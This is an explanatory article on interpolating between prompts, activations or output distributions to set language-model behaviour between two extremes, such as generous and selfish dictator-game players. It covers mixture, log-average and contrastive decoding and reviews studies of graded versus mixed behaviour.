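# Interpolating between prompts or activations to get intermediate behaviour from a language model, and how reliable it is

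## What it means to set a model's behaviour between two extremes

A language model is a program that continues text. Its instructions, called the prompt, strongly shape the continuation. For example, a model told to be generous will usually share a sum of money more evenly than the same model told to be selfish. Interpolation is the attempt to get behaviour between two such extremes by using a setting between two opposed prompts, or between the internal numbers those prompts produce in the model. The extremes are called endpoints, a word that can refer to the prompts, the internal numbers or the resulting behaviours.

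It is hard to specify a degree of something in ordinary language. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on adjustable instruction-following, opens with the instruction "Keep it short", which doesn't specify how short. A user who gets too terse an answer has to rephrase the instruction and try again. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) gives the example of wanting a response 25% simpler, which is easier to express as a number than in words. A numerical dial would solve this problem, provided that the model's behaviour matches the setting.

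### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. In a simplified version with four candidates, "all" has a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution from the longer text. If the routine drew "all", the probability of "the" is now 77%. This process repeats until the routine draws a token that marks the end.

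The probabilities come from scores called logits, which can be any positive or negative number. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 100%. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the four percentages above. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before this step sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it rises to 95%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Temperature controls how varied the output is rather than moving the model between two behaviours, but it affects how well methods that do this appear to work.

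Between the incoming text and the logits lie the model's layers. The model begins by looking up each token in a table of input embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens. Each token's embedding starts a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in; Jurafsky and Martin put the usual number of layers at anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as a plain sum:

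new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part processes each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, an open model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which gives about 131,000 numbers per token across all layers. Changing the prompt changes these activations but not the weights, which are the numbers fixed in training. A prompt can therefore affect behaviour only through the activations, which is why editing them directly might produce a similar effect, or half of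 it.

### Where to blend two behaviours

The easiest way to set intermediate behaviour is through the wording of the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. A user can ask for a moderately generous answer, or for generosity of 5 out of 10. How generous the answer is then depends on the model's training.

One can also interpolate between input embeddings by averaging the vectors of two prompts before they reach the first layer. The averaged vectors may not correspond to any words, so the model can receive an input that nobody could have typed.

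Researchers can edit the activations in a model's layers. Some methods interpolate between activations stored from two prompts. Others add a vector that represents a behaviour. Researchers often compute this vector from the difference between activations under opposing prompts, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes. Editing either embeddings or activations requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial chat services do not offer.

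Interpolating at the output means running the model on both prompts, combining the two next-token distributions, and sampling the next token from the result. *DIAL* reports that this takes two passes through the model per token, while editing activations takes one.

These places differ in how much computation follows the blend. Combining output probabilities determines exactly which distribution the next token will come from, but not what the whole text will look like. Averaged embeddings still have to pass through every layer of the model, so the only way to find out what the blend does is to run the model.

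One can also interpolate between the weights of two separately trained models. For each of five style attributes, such as formality and politeness, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis trained two models at opposite extremes. They found that moving between the weights changed the text predictably and that most attributes had little effect on one another, though humour and formality were among the exceptions. This method needs a trained model for each extreme, whereas interpolating between prompts or activations needs only a single unchanged model.

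### The interpolation coefficient

The interpolation coefficient is the number that states how far a setting lies from the first endpoint towards the second. For embeddings, activations and probabilities alike, the basic formula is a weighted average:

blend = (1 − α) × first endpoint + α × second endpoint

The formula returns the first endpoint when α is 0, the midpoint when α is 0.5, and the second endpoint when α is 1. If two activations had only two numbers each, (2, 0) and (0, 4), the blend would be (1.5, 1) at α = 0.25. At α = 1.5 it would be (−1, 6), which lies outside the line segment between the endpoints.

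A coefficient below 0 or above 1 is extrapolation, which amplifies the difference between the endpoints instead of blending them. *DIAL*, which combines the distributions with and without an instruction, treats a coefficient of 1 as ordinary prompting, values between 0 and 1 as a weakened instruction and values above 1 as a strengthened one. Above 2, coherence (how fluent, relevant and consistent the text is) deteriorates. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found a similar limit for weights, with unpredictable results beyond about −1 and 2. Interpolation and extrapolation therefore need to be tested separately.

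The numerical settings also can't be compared from one paper to the next, because a setting means something only relative to its endpoints and formula. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025), which combines next-token distributions to simulate personality traits, runs one of its formulas from 0 to 1 and another, in some experiments, from −30 to 30.

Equal steps in the coefficient also do not guarantee equal steps in behaviour. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the second token's logit is 4 below the first's at one endpoint and 4 above it at the other. Blending the logits linearly gives the second token a probability of 2% at α = 0, 12% at 0.25, 50% at 0.5, 88% at 0.75 and 98% at 1. Most of the change happens between α = 0.25 and 0.75, even though softmax is the only non-linear step in this example. A blend made in an early layer goes through many more non-linear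 steps before it reaches the output.

A model's default behaviour can also be surprisingly close to one extreme. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum with another. The model gave away 22.1% on average under a prompt that described the player as selfish, and 49.1% under one that described the player as generous. With no such description it gave 46.4%, about nine tenths of the way from the selfish figure to the generous one. The human average, roughly 28%, is only about a fifth of the way along. Getting this model to match the human average therefore requires a setting far from its default and fairly close to the selfish extreme.

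### Three meanings of "intermediate"

However, an average does not determine what the model does on any one occasion. Yeh and colleagues present the dictator game as sharing $100 of rewards with a coworker, and note that fair-minded players tend to give $50, while selfish ones give little or nothing. Suppose that one endpoint prompt always leads the model to give $0 and the other always leads it to give $50, and someone sets the coefficient to 0.5.

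The model might give $25 every time. This is graded behaviour, where each output shows the trait to an intermediate degree. Or the model might give $0 in half of its runs and $50 in the other half. This is mixed behaviour, where some outputs resemble one endpoint and some the other, so only their average is intermediate. Both behaviours average $25, but no coworker receives that amount when the behaviour is mixed.

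Combined behaviour means two different traits in one output. The task also asks for a rationale, so a reply could give $50 and justify it in a cold, formal tone. This reply has both traits, possibly each at full strength, rather than being halfway between generous and formal. A blend of a "generous" prompt and a "formal" prompt may aim for this result. Success then means that both traits are present, so each needs its own score.

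Mixed behaviour arises from the way models generate text. Suppose the reply begins with the amount, and the selfish prompt gives a 98% probability of $0 and 1% each for $25 and $50, while the generous prompt gives 98% for $50 and 1% for each of the others. The average of the two distributions is 49.5% for $0, 1% for $25 and 49.5% for $50. Sampling from an even blend of the probabilities is therefore nearly a coin toss between the extremes, and the rationale then has to follow from the amount already given. With greedy decoding, the model would give the same amount every time, but the probabilities would still be split, and a slight change in the coefficient could flip the amount from $0 to $50.

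Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, interpolated between the weights of two models, one trained to answer directly and one to write out its reasoning first. They counted how many responses contained the marker that closes an explicit reasoning passage. On three benchmarks, the share was between 1% and 4% at a coefficient of 0.4, between 60% and 70% at 0.5, and almost 100% at 0.6. Because each response either has the marker or doesn't, this count can't show whether individual responses were intermediate, but it does show how narrow the range of intermediate settings can be.

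Many published results don show whether intermediate behaviour is graded or mixed. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis generated three continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and reported average attribute scores, which rose smoothly with the coefficient. Graded behaviour would produce smooth averages, but so would mixed behaviour if the proportion of outputs from each extreme shifted gradually. Telling the two apart requires the spread of individual scores. In the $100 example, the standard deviation (a measure of how far results lie from their average) is $0 in the graded case and $25 in the mixed one.

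### What people want intermediate settings for

Personality simulation is among the more developed uses. Psychologists describe traits such as agreeableness as spectra, and Yeh and colleagues point out that prompts for the extremes are easy to write while the intermediate settings are the ones "most human subjects occupy". They also search for the coefficient that best reproduces one person's decisions. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) likewise searches for the steering strength (the multiplier on an added behaviour vector) that produces a chosen behaviour, such as a simulated player switching from one option to the other at a given point.

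Mixed behaviour can be appropriate when simulating a population. In the meta-analysis behind the human average of 28%, 36% of players gave nothing and 17% split the money equally. A simulated population in which everyone gave 28% would match the average but miss this variation between people. For a single moderately generous character, the researcher presumably wants graded behaviour, or at least a spread no wider than that person would show.

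Mixing replies from the two extremes is less acceptable when a slider sets tone or style. The applications in *DIAL* include a user who wants a slightly Shakespearean reminder to drink water, a parent who sets how child-safe a scary story should be, and a company that sets how strictly its assistant avoids investment advice. A user who sets formality to the middle and gets some stiff replies and some chatty ones has not got the moderate formality they asked for. Mixing would be worse for the company, because a rule set to half strength would allow the unwanted advice in roughly half of conversations.

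Others want to moderate a trait without removing it. *MidSteer* (2026), a mathematical framework for editing activations, describes the simplest method, which is to measure how far an activation extends along a concept's direction, multiply that amount by a strength β, and subtract the result along the same direction. If the activation extends 6 units, a β of 0.5 leaves 3 units and a β of 1 leaves none, which erases the concept. A β of 2 leaves −6, which in this framework counts as switching to another concept. The change to the activation is exact, but whether halving it makes a reply half as flattering or half as angry has to be tested, because that depends on the rest of the model.

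## Asking for an intermediate level in the prompt

Asking for a specific level in the prompt, such as humour at level 2 out of 4, takes less effort than any other method. Editing activations or output probabilities is therefore worthwhile only if it works better.

### Writing the prompt

A prompt can express a degree with an adverb ("slightly more formal") or a number. A number alone is ambiguous, so the prompt also has to state the scale and what its ends mean. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) used a template that gives the model a text and a writing task, then names a concept and a desired level, such as 1/4. The template also defines the ends of the scale: 0/4 means the concept is absent, and 4/4 means it is present to the maximum. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) uses a similar line, "formality: 2/7", as the baseline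 for a slider that acts on next-token probabilities.

Such a template defines the ends of the scale but leaves the model to interpret the levels in between. In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tried to define five levels of a personality trait with adjectives. They also split intensity into five parts: how often the trait appears, how deeply it affects thoughts and feelings, how easily something triggers it, how much effort goes into expressing it, and how willing the character is to act on it. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) instead puts all of psychology's Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) into one prompt, with an intensity for each.

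### One concept at a time

Labroo and colleagues measured how well models follow requested levels of six concepts: humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality. Their main tests used three open models with 11 to 14 billion weights (Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B). The three tasks were to argue for a claim, continue a short story, and turn structured data into a sentence. Each task had 75 items, and for each item the model wrote one text at every level from 0 to 4.

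GPT-4.1 then compared the five texts two at a time and picked the one with more of the concept. It judged each pair in both orders, since a text's position can affect the choice. These comparisons gave a ranking of the five texts. The researchers compared this ranking with the requested order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They averaged the correlations over the 75 items.

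To check the judge, they showed some of its rankings to three people, whose agreement totalled 14 out of 18 points. The check was small, and it was lenient because the people reacted to a finished ranking instead of making their own.

With a single concept, Gemma and Qwen scored at least 0.87 on everything except clarity. Gemma scored 0.94 or 0.95 on humour in all three tasks. Llama was weaker, scoring 0.73 to 0.81 on humour.

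Clarity was much harder to control. In arguments, Llama scored −0.02, so the requested level was almost unrelated to how clear the text was. Gemma scored 0.52 and Qwen 0.65. Both scored about 0.9 in stories, so a prompt that works for one task may fail for another. The scores for arguments were possibly low because these models rarely write an unclear argument even when asked, which would make it hard for the judge to tell the levels apart, but the experiment didn't test this.

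### Two concepts at once

Labroo and colleagues also asked for two concepts in the same prompt, such as humour at 2/4 and persuasiveness at 4/4. They chose pairs that earlier researchers had treated as distinct, so in principle a writer could adjust one without affecting the other. In one version, they kept the second concept at a fixed level while varying the first across all five levels. In the other, they set the second concept to a random level for each text.

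The table gives the results for structured data. In each cell, the first number is the score for the concept alone, and the second is the score when the concept paired with it took random levels.

| Concept (partner) | Llama 11B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.73 → 0.17 | 0.94 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.81 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.89 → 0.51 | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.99 → 0.83 |
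| Clarity (politeness) | 0.21 → 0.08 | 0.15 → −0.19 | 0.64 → 0.38 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.97 → 0.63 | 0.93 → 0.76 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.80 → 0.22 | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.96 → 0.86 |
| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.66 → 0.40 | 0.95 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.75 |

Every score on this task fell. Llama lost nearly all control of humour, while Qwen kept most of its control. Llama's humour score had already dropped to 0.31 when persuasiveness stayed at a fixed level, so most of the loss came from mentioning a second concept at all. Scores didn't fall on every task, as Llama's politeness score in arguments was 0.76 alone and 0.77 with random levels of clarity.

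One published example shows how control over humour can be lost when the prompt also asks for persuasiveness. The data linked a man named Sundiata Gaines to a Georgia team. When the prompt set only humour, Llama wrote at 0/4 that he was a member of the team, and at 4/4 it joked that his team spirit was as strong as the local diner's peach cobbler. When the prompt also asked for persuasiveness at 3/4, the peach cobbler joke appeared even at humour 0/4. Steering vectors can also interfere with one another.

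### What a rank correlation leaves out

For five texts without ties, Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 20

If two neighbouring texts swap places, each is off by one rank, the sum is 2, and ρ is 0.9. A model would therefore average 0.95 if half its items were in perfect order and the other half each had one such swap.

The formula uses only the order of the texts, so it contains no information about the distances between them. Suppose a reader scores the humour of each text from 0 to 100, and three models produce the following results:

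| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 1 |
| Bunched at the ends | 0 | 3 | 6 | 97 | 100 | 1 |
| Simple switch | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.87 |

The first two models both get a perfect score, although a user who asks the second for medium humour gets almost none. The third has no intermediate setting, but it still scores 0.87 if equally funny texts share a rank, which is higher than any two-concept result in the previous table. A model can therefore get a high correlation without any graded behaviour.

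Llama's humorous arguments suggest that this happens in practice. In an example about online privacy, the text at level 0 is sober. Level 1 compares technology companies to nightclub bouncers and describes internet users wearing neon signs that invite advertisers. Level 2 reuses the neon sign. The largest increase in humour is between levels 0 and 1, so no setting gives a light touch of humour. In a story that was supposed to become steadily more persuasive, levels 2 and 3 are identical word for word.

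Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, found the same kind of bunching in numerical answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, set the share of time that architects spend on innovation after being told that they should spend "slightly" more time on it, or the same instruction with one of nine other adverbs. With greedy decoding, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50%, while the strongest words, "drastically" and "dramatically", led to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as a call for restraint. The ten words produced only five different median shares, but the rank correlation with their expected order was 0.845. Tabach chose that order and did not check it with human readers.

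The words also changed meaning with the situation. When the prompt said that the share was currently 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Prompts that asked for an exact percentage got it. Asking for a number is reliable when the output is itself a number, but humour and formality have no agreed unit.

### Tests on larger models

Labroo and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion weights. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) included larger ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. They scored each attribute from 0 to 1 with a fixed formula and measured how far each output was from its target. The prompts used "slightly" for requested changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no adverb for changes in between.

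The researchers separated two kinds of error, which they call miscalibration and orthogonality. Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the actual change that went in directions the user didn't request. Suppose a user asks for 0.4 more formality, and the rewrite adds 0.2 to formality and 0.2 to reading difficulty. The shortfall is half the request, so miscalibration is 0.5. The text moved √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, in total, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

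Larger models came closer to the requested degree, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B model. Some of the remaining error may reflect disagreement about what "slightly" means. Side effects hardly decreased with size. The best median orthogonality, from Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.718, roughly the level in the example above. This model also did worse when a request went against the usual association between two attributes, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Its median error was 0.535 for these requests and 0.404 for those that moved both attributes the same way. Interference between attributes therefore persists in models much larger than those Labroo and colleagues tested.

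Changing the wording to state a level from 1 to 10 brought only a minor improvement on Llama 3.1 8B. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. The best of four rewrites from this small model had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. However, the method requires an automatic way to measure the attribute, and each doubling of the number of rewrites reduced the error by at most 0.031.

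Chittem and colleagues tested personality control in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found that their five levels gave more consistent control than prompts that only describe a trait as present. One such prompt, which described Claude as a warm person, lowered its warmth score on a five-point questionnaire by 2.6 points from a default of 4.9. An endpoint prompt therefore needs testing before anyone looks for a midpoint. Changing the level of one trait also shifted closely related traits.

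None of these experiments repeats the two-concept test on a large model, and none includes the leading models of late 2026. Larger models matched the requested degree more accurately in the rewriting test, so the newest models may well do better still, but there is no direct evidence of how evenly they space their levels or how well they control two concepts independently.

### Middling and conflicting personas

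A prompt can also describe a person with a middling personality. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with those of real people. When the models had to infer traits from a person's writing, their answers were more convincing for people near the middle of a trait than for people at the extremes, whose predicted answers often drifted towards the average. When the prompt stated the person's actual Big Five profile, only GPT-4 used it convincingly, and not for every trait. A model can thus give a suitably middling answer without using the description. To rule this out, a tester has to check that the same kind of prompt also produces extreme answers for extreme personalities.

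Another option is to put both endpoints in one prompt and hope for an intermediate answer. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed personas of equal standing, such as a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider. Across eight such pairs, 45% of the answers took one side, 30% blended the two into a single position, 23% answered from each side separately, and 2% declined to answer.

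The one-sided answers were split almost evenly, with 52% for the first persona and 48% for the second. This is mixed behaviour, although its average would look balanced. The judge model placed 35% of the blends closer to one persona, which leaves only about a fifth of all answers both blended and centred. A second judge model placed 54% of the blends off centre. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the blends leaned towards the buyer.

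*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a related failure in a model trained to play personas. When asked to play a social liberal who supports military spending, the model often expressed one consistent outlook instead of the mixed one. The proposed causes are a training objective that penalises contradiction and training data with too few unconventional combinations of views.

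The way a prompt combines two personas also affects the result. Lee and colleagues found that telling the model it held two personas at once produced more answers that presented separate sides, while merging the descriptions without naming the personas produced more one-sided answers. Minor rewording, such as replacing "both A and B" with "A as well as B", made little difference. Phrasing changed the form of the answers much more than their average position between the two personas, so rephrasing the prompt is not a dependable way to correct a blend that favours one persona.

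## Mixing the next-word predictions of two prompts

When a single prompt describes two opposed personas, the model determines how they combine. The alternative is to run the model on a separate prompt for each persona and blend the next-word predictions with a formula that fixes each persona's weight at every token.

### The procedure

The two prompts should set the same task and differ only in the behaviour they describe, for example a generous and a selfish player of the dictator game. Generation then repeats four steps:

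1. Run the model on both prompts, each followed by the reply so far, to get two next-token distributions.
2. Combine the distributions, using an interpolation coefficient to weight them.
3. Sample one token from the combined distribution.
4. Append this token to both contexts.

Both contexts contain the same reply, so the model sometimes has to continue a sentence it would almost never write under one of the prompts alone.

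Each token requires one pass through the model per prompt. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) measured roughly twice the computation of ordinary prompting. Running both prompts in parallel on a graphics processor keeps the delay from doubling too. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) reduced the delay further with speculative sampling. The model drafts several tokens under one prompt, then checks them all under the other in a single pass. It discards the first token that fails the check and everything after it. The checking rule leaves the final distribution unchanged. With two prompts, this technique cut the time per token from about 49 milliseconds to between 30 and 33, compared with 25 for a single prompt without it.

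The method also needs the probability of each candidate token under both prompts. Open models provide the logits directly. As He and colleagues point out, a commercial interface also works if it returns log-probabilities. An interface that lists only the few most probable tokens is less useful, because a token may appear in one prompt's list but not the other's.

### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

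The simplest formula, mixture decoding, takes the basic weighted average of each token's probabilities under prompt A (the first endpoint) and prompt B (the second).

Another option is to average the logarithms, then rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to 100%:

log of blended probability = (1 − α) × log-probability under A + α × log-probability under B − a constant

Averaging logits gives the same result as averaging log-probabilities, because for a given prompt the two differ by the same amount for every token, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes that difference.

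Suppose a player in the dictator game can give $0, $25 or $50, and the reply begins with the amount. Prompt A describes a generous player and prompt B a selfish one. With α at 0.5, the two formulas give:

| | $0 | $25 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A alone | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Prompt B alone | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Average of probabilities | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| Average of logarithms | 34% | 32% | 34% |

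Averaging the logarithms evenly amounts to multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root. This gives √(0.01 × 0.90), or about 0.095, for each of $0 and $50, and 0.09 for $25. The three numbers add up to about 0.28, so the share for $25 is 32%.

The difference comes from how each formula handles disagreement between the prompts. Under plain averaging, a token keeps a high probability if it is very likely under either prompt, whereas under log averaging, a token that is very improbable under one prompt loses most of its probability, however likely it is under the other. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes plain averaging as seeking coverage and log averaging as seeking consensus. Both minimise a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another, but they take the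 divergence in opposite directions. The direction used in plain averaging penalises leaving out tokens that either prompt makes likely, while the one used in log averaging penalises including tokens that either prompt makes unlikely.

Log averaging can't produce a middle option that both prompts rule out. In the table, $25 is still slightly less likely than either extreme, and the standard deviation of the payout falls only from $24 to $21. If each prompt gave $25 a probability of 1% and a different extreme 98%, log averaging would raise $25 to just 5%. If each gave $25 a probability of 20% and a different extreme 79%, log averaging would raise $25 to 53%. Endpoint prompts that leave some room for moderate answers are therefore better for getting graded behaviour.

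The choice of formula also matters with greedy decoding. In the version where $25 has a probability of 20% under both prompts, plain averaging never makes $25 the most probable amount, so the payout jumps from $50 to $0 at α = 0.5. With log averaging, the payout is $50 up to about α = 0.31, then $25 up to about 0.69, then $0.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding starts from one prompt and adds a multiple of the difference between the two:

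blended logit = logit under A + λ × (logit under A − logit under B)

This looks like a different method, but rearranging it gives (1 + λ) × A − λ × B, which is log averaging with α = −λ. At λ = 0 the result is prompt A, at −0.5 it is the midpoint, and at −1 it is prompt B. Any positive λ, or any λ below −1, is extrapolation. In the payout example, the probabilities are:

| λ | Position | $0 | $25 | $50 |
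|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beyond A | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0 | Prompt A | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| −0.25 | Between | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| −0.5 | Midpoint | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| −0.75 | Between | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| −1 | Prompt B | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| −2 | Beyond B | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The probability of the moderate payout rises between the endpoints and falls to nearly zero beyond them. We can therefore infer little about λ = −0.5 from results at λ = 10 or λ = −10.

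Yeh and colleagues tested these formulas most directly, in experiments on simulated personality, but their paper prints the contrastive formula with probabilities instead of logits. As printed, the formula would change prompt A's probabilities at λ = 0, where it should leave them unchanged. For example, it would turn 1%, 9% and 90% into 22%, 24% and 54%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a token that prompt A makes certain would end up with a probability of about 0.003%, so the text would be gibberish. Their experiments produced usable answers at λ = 0, so the code probably used logits or log-probabilities, as He and colleagues explicitly do in their version. The comparisons below assume this.

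### Earlier uses

Contrastive decoding was first used to improve text quality by contrasting a strong model with a weak one to remove habits typical of the weak one. According to Yeh and colleagues, other researchers then used it to expose social biases and to tailor text to individual readers. In 2023, Dekoninck and colleagues combined many such methods in model arithmetic, a system that lets users add and subtract prompts, whole models and classifiers (programs that score a text for some attribute).

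They tested how evenly this controls an attribute by having the model complete 1,000 tasks while they varied one weight at a time, such as the weight on a "happy" or "simple" prompt. Classifiers then scored the text for each attribute. Most attributes rose smoothly and almost linearly with their relative weight. The exception was sports content, which barely rose until its relative weight passed 1, because the formula for sports included a counterweight. The text stayed fluent. Its highest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 6.2, against 4.8 for the worst of the individual prompts. The classifier scores are averages, so an intermediate score could mean that each text showed the attribute moderately or that some texts showed it strongly and others weakly.

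One of their examples shows a blend failing to produce combined behaviour. They asked Llama 2 13B what a UFO is. When a single prompt described the speaker as both alien and human, the reply was entirely alien. Averaging the log-probabilities from an "alien" prompt and a "human" prompt equally produced a chatty reply that was mostly human. A third method, called union, takes the higher of the two probabilities for each token and rescales the results. With union, the speaker greeted a "fellow human" and then mentioned its fellow beings from a numbered Earth.

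Union works here because words typical of either speaker stay likely. In the payout example it would have the opposite of the intended effect, because both extremes would keep their 90% before rescaling and $25 would fall from 9% to 5%. Someone who wants two traits in one reply may therefore need a different formula from someone who wants a moderate amount of one trait.

### How the first words commit the rest

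Sampling from an even average of the two prompts' next-token probabilities is the same as tossing a fair coin before every token and drawing from prompt A's distribution on heads and prompt B's on tails. If "$0" is sampled early in the reply, it becomes part of both contexts, and the model is then likely to justify keeping everything even under the generous prompt. Later tosses choose between two similar distributions, so the whole reply resembles a reply to the selfish prompt.

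This commitment is weaker if the amount comes last. An opening such as "I worked for this" makes a low payout more likely, but the reply can still change direction. A strong prompt may also override the text so far, so one sentence can support keeping the money and the next can support fairness. Although the coefficient stays constant, its effect depends on the words already sampled.

Blending whole replies would give different results. Averaging the probabilities of whole replies is equivalent to choosing one prompt at random at the start and generating the entire reply from it, which produces mixed behaviour. A log average over whole replies favours those that are plausible under both prompts from beginning to end. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the number of possible replies is unlimited.

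Chan and colleagues showed with a small example how far the token-by-token version can depart from this ideal. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for physicists who also wrote books. They generated 200 completions by multiplying the next-token probabilities, then scored each completion by both methods. The token-by-token method scored "a great guy" too high and "Carl Sagan" too low. The word "a" is a likely start under both prompts, so it gets a high score before it is clear that nothing specific will follow.

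The researchers then prompted GPT-2 directly with "My favorite physicist and author is" and compared the probabilities. The whole-reply scores correlated with the direct prompt at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at 0.090, which is indistinguishable from zero. A log-averaged blend of a generous and a selfish player may likewise begin with bland words that suit both, which would delay the choice of amount without making it moderate.

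Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial replies in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the whole-reply blend, and repeatedly copies the promising ones while dropping the others. On a range of text generation tasks, multiplying probabilities consistently beat averaging them, and keeping more partial replies could improve the results further, though each extra one requires more computation. The tasks measured accuracy, so they do not show whether the method yields intermediate personalities.

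### Personality questionnaires

Yeh and colleagues compared mixture and contrastive decoding on a questionnaire for the Big Five traits, which divides each trait into six facets, such as order and self-discipline for conscientiousness. For each test, they put example answers about three facets in the prompt, along with a description of the trait as low, middling or high. The model then answered the questions about the other three facets on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They tested all 20 ways of choosing the three example facets.

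The reported correlations range from 0.69 for openness to 0.83 for conscientiousness and extraversion. It is unclear what they measure. The caption describes them as correlations between the targeted level and the model's answers, which would be a test of prompting, but the text describes them as correlations between the interpolation coefficient and the trait score.

To interpolate, they paired each trait prompt with a control prompt of irrelevant opinions, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. As the coefficient moved towards the trait prompt, the answers matched the targeted scores more closely under both formulas. The rise was gradual with contrastive decoding, but mixture decoding tended to jump between extremes. This may be because a questionnaire answer is a choice from a short list and, as in the payout example, averaging probabilities moves weight from the most likely answer under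 one prompt to the most likely answer under the other, without adding any to the answers in between.

However, mixture decoding used values from 0 to 1, all of which lie between the two prompts, while contrastive decoding used values from −10 to 0, of which only those from −1 to 0 lie between them. A contrastive decoding curve that looks gradual over the whole range could still change abruptly in its last tenth, the part between the prompts.

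Settings below −1 also have no clear meaning when one endpoint is a neutral prompt. They push the model away from the trait description, which is not the same as pushing it towards the opposite trait. He and colleagues tested this with the question "Tell me about Newton's second law" and two contexts, one from a user proficient in science and one from a user weak in it. At a coefficient of −3, both contexts produced nearly the same textbook explanation. He and colleagues suggest that a description has many opposites, including being good at art or average at science, and that subtracting it gives some average of these. Two opposed prompts avoid the problem because the second one specifies the opposite.

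### Decisions in games

For the dictator game, Yeh and colleagues did use opposed prompts, this time for traits from HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to the Big Five. They wrote the prompts as concrete statements, such as "You never take advantage of others", and shuffled the order of the statements to get some variation. They then measured how the payout changed with λ:

| Trait | Correlation with payout | Rank correlation |
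|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Agreeableness | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Emotionality | −0.03 | −0.08 |

The traits rank in the same order as in studies of human players, where honesty-humility has the strongest link with generosity and emotionality has none. The emotionality result is a useful check because it shows that the effect of large coefficients on the payout depends on what the prompts say.

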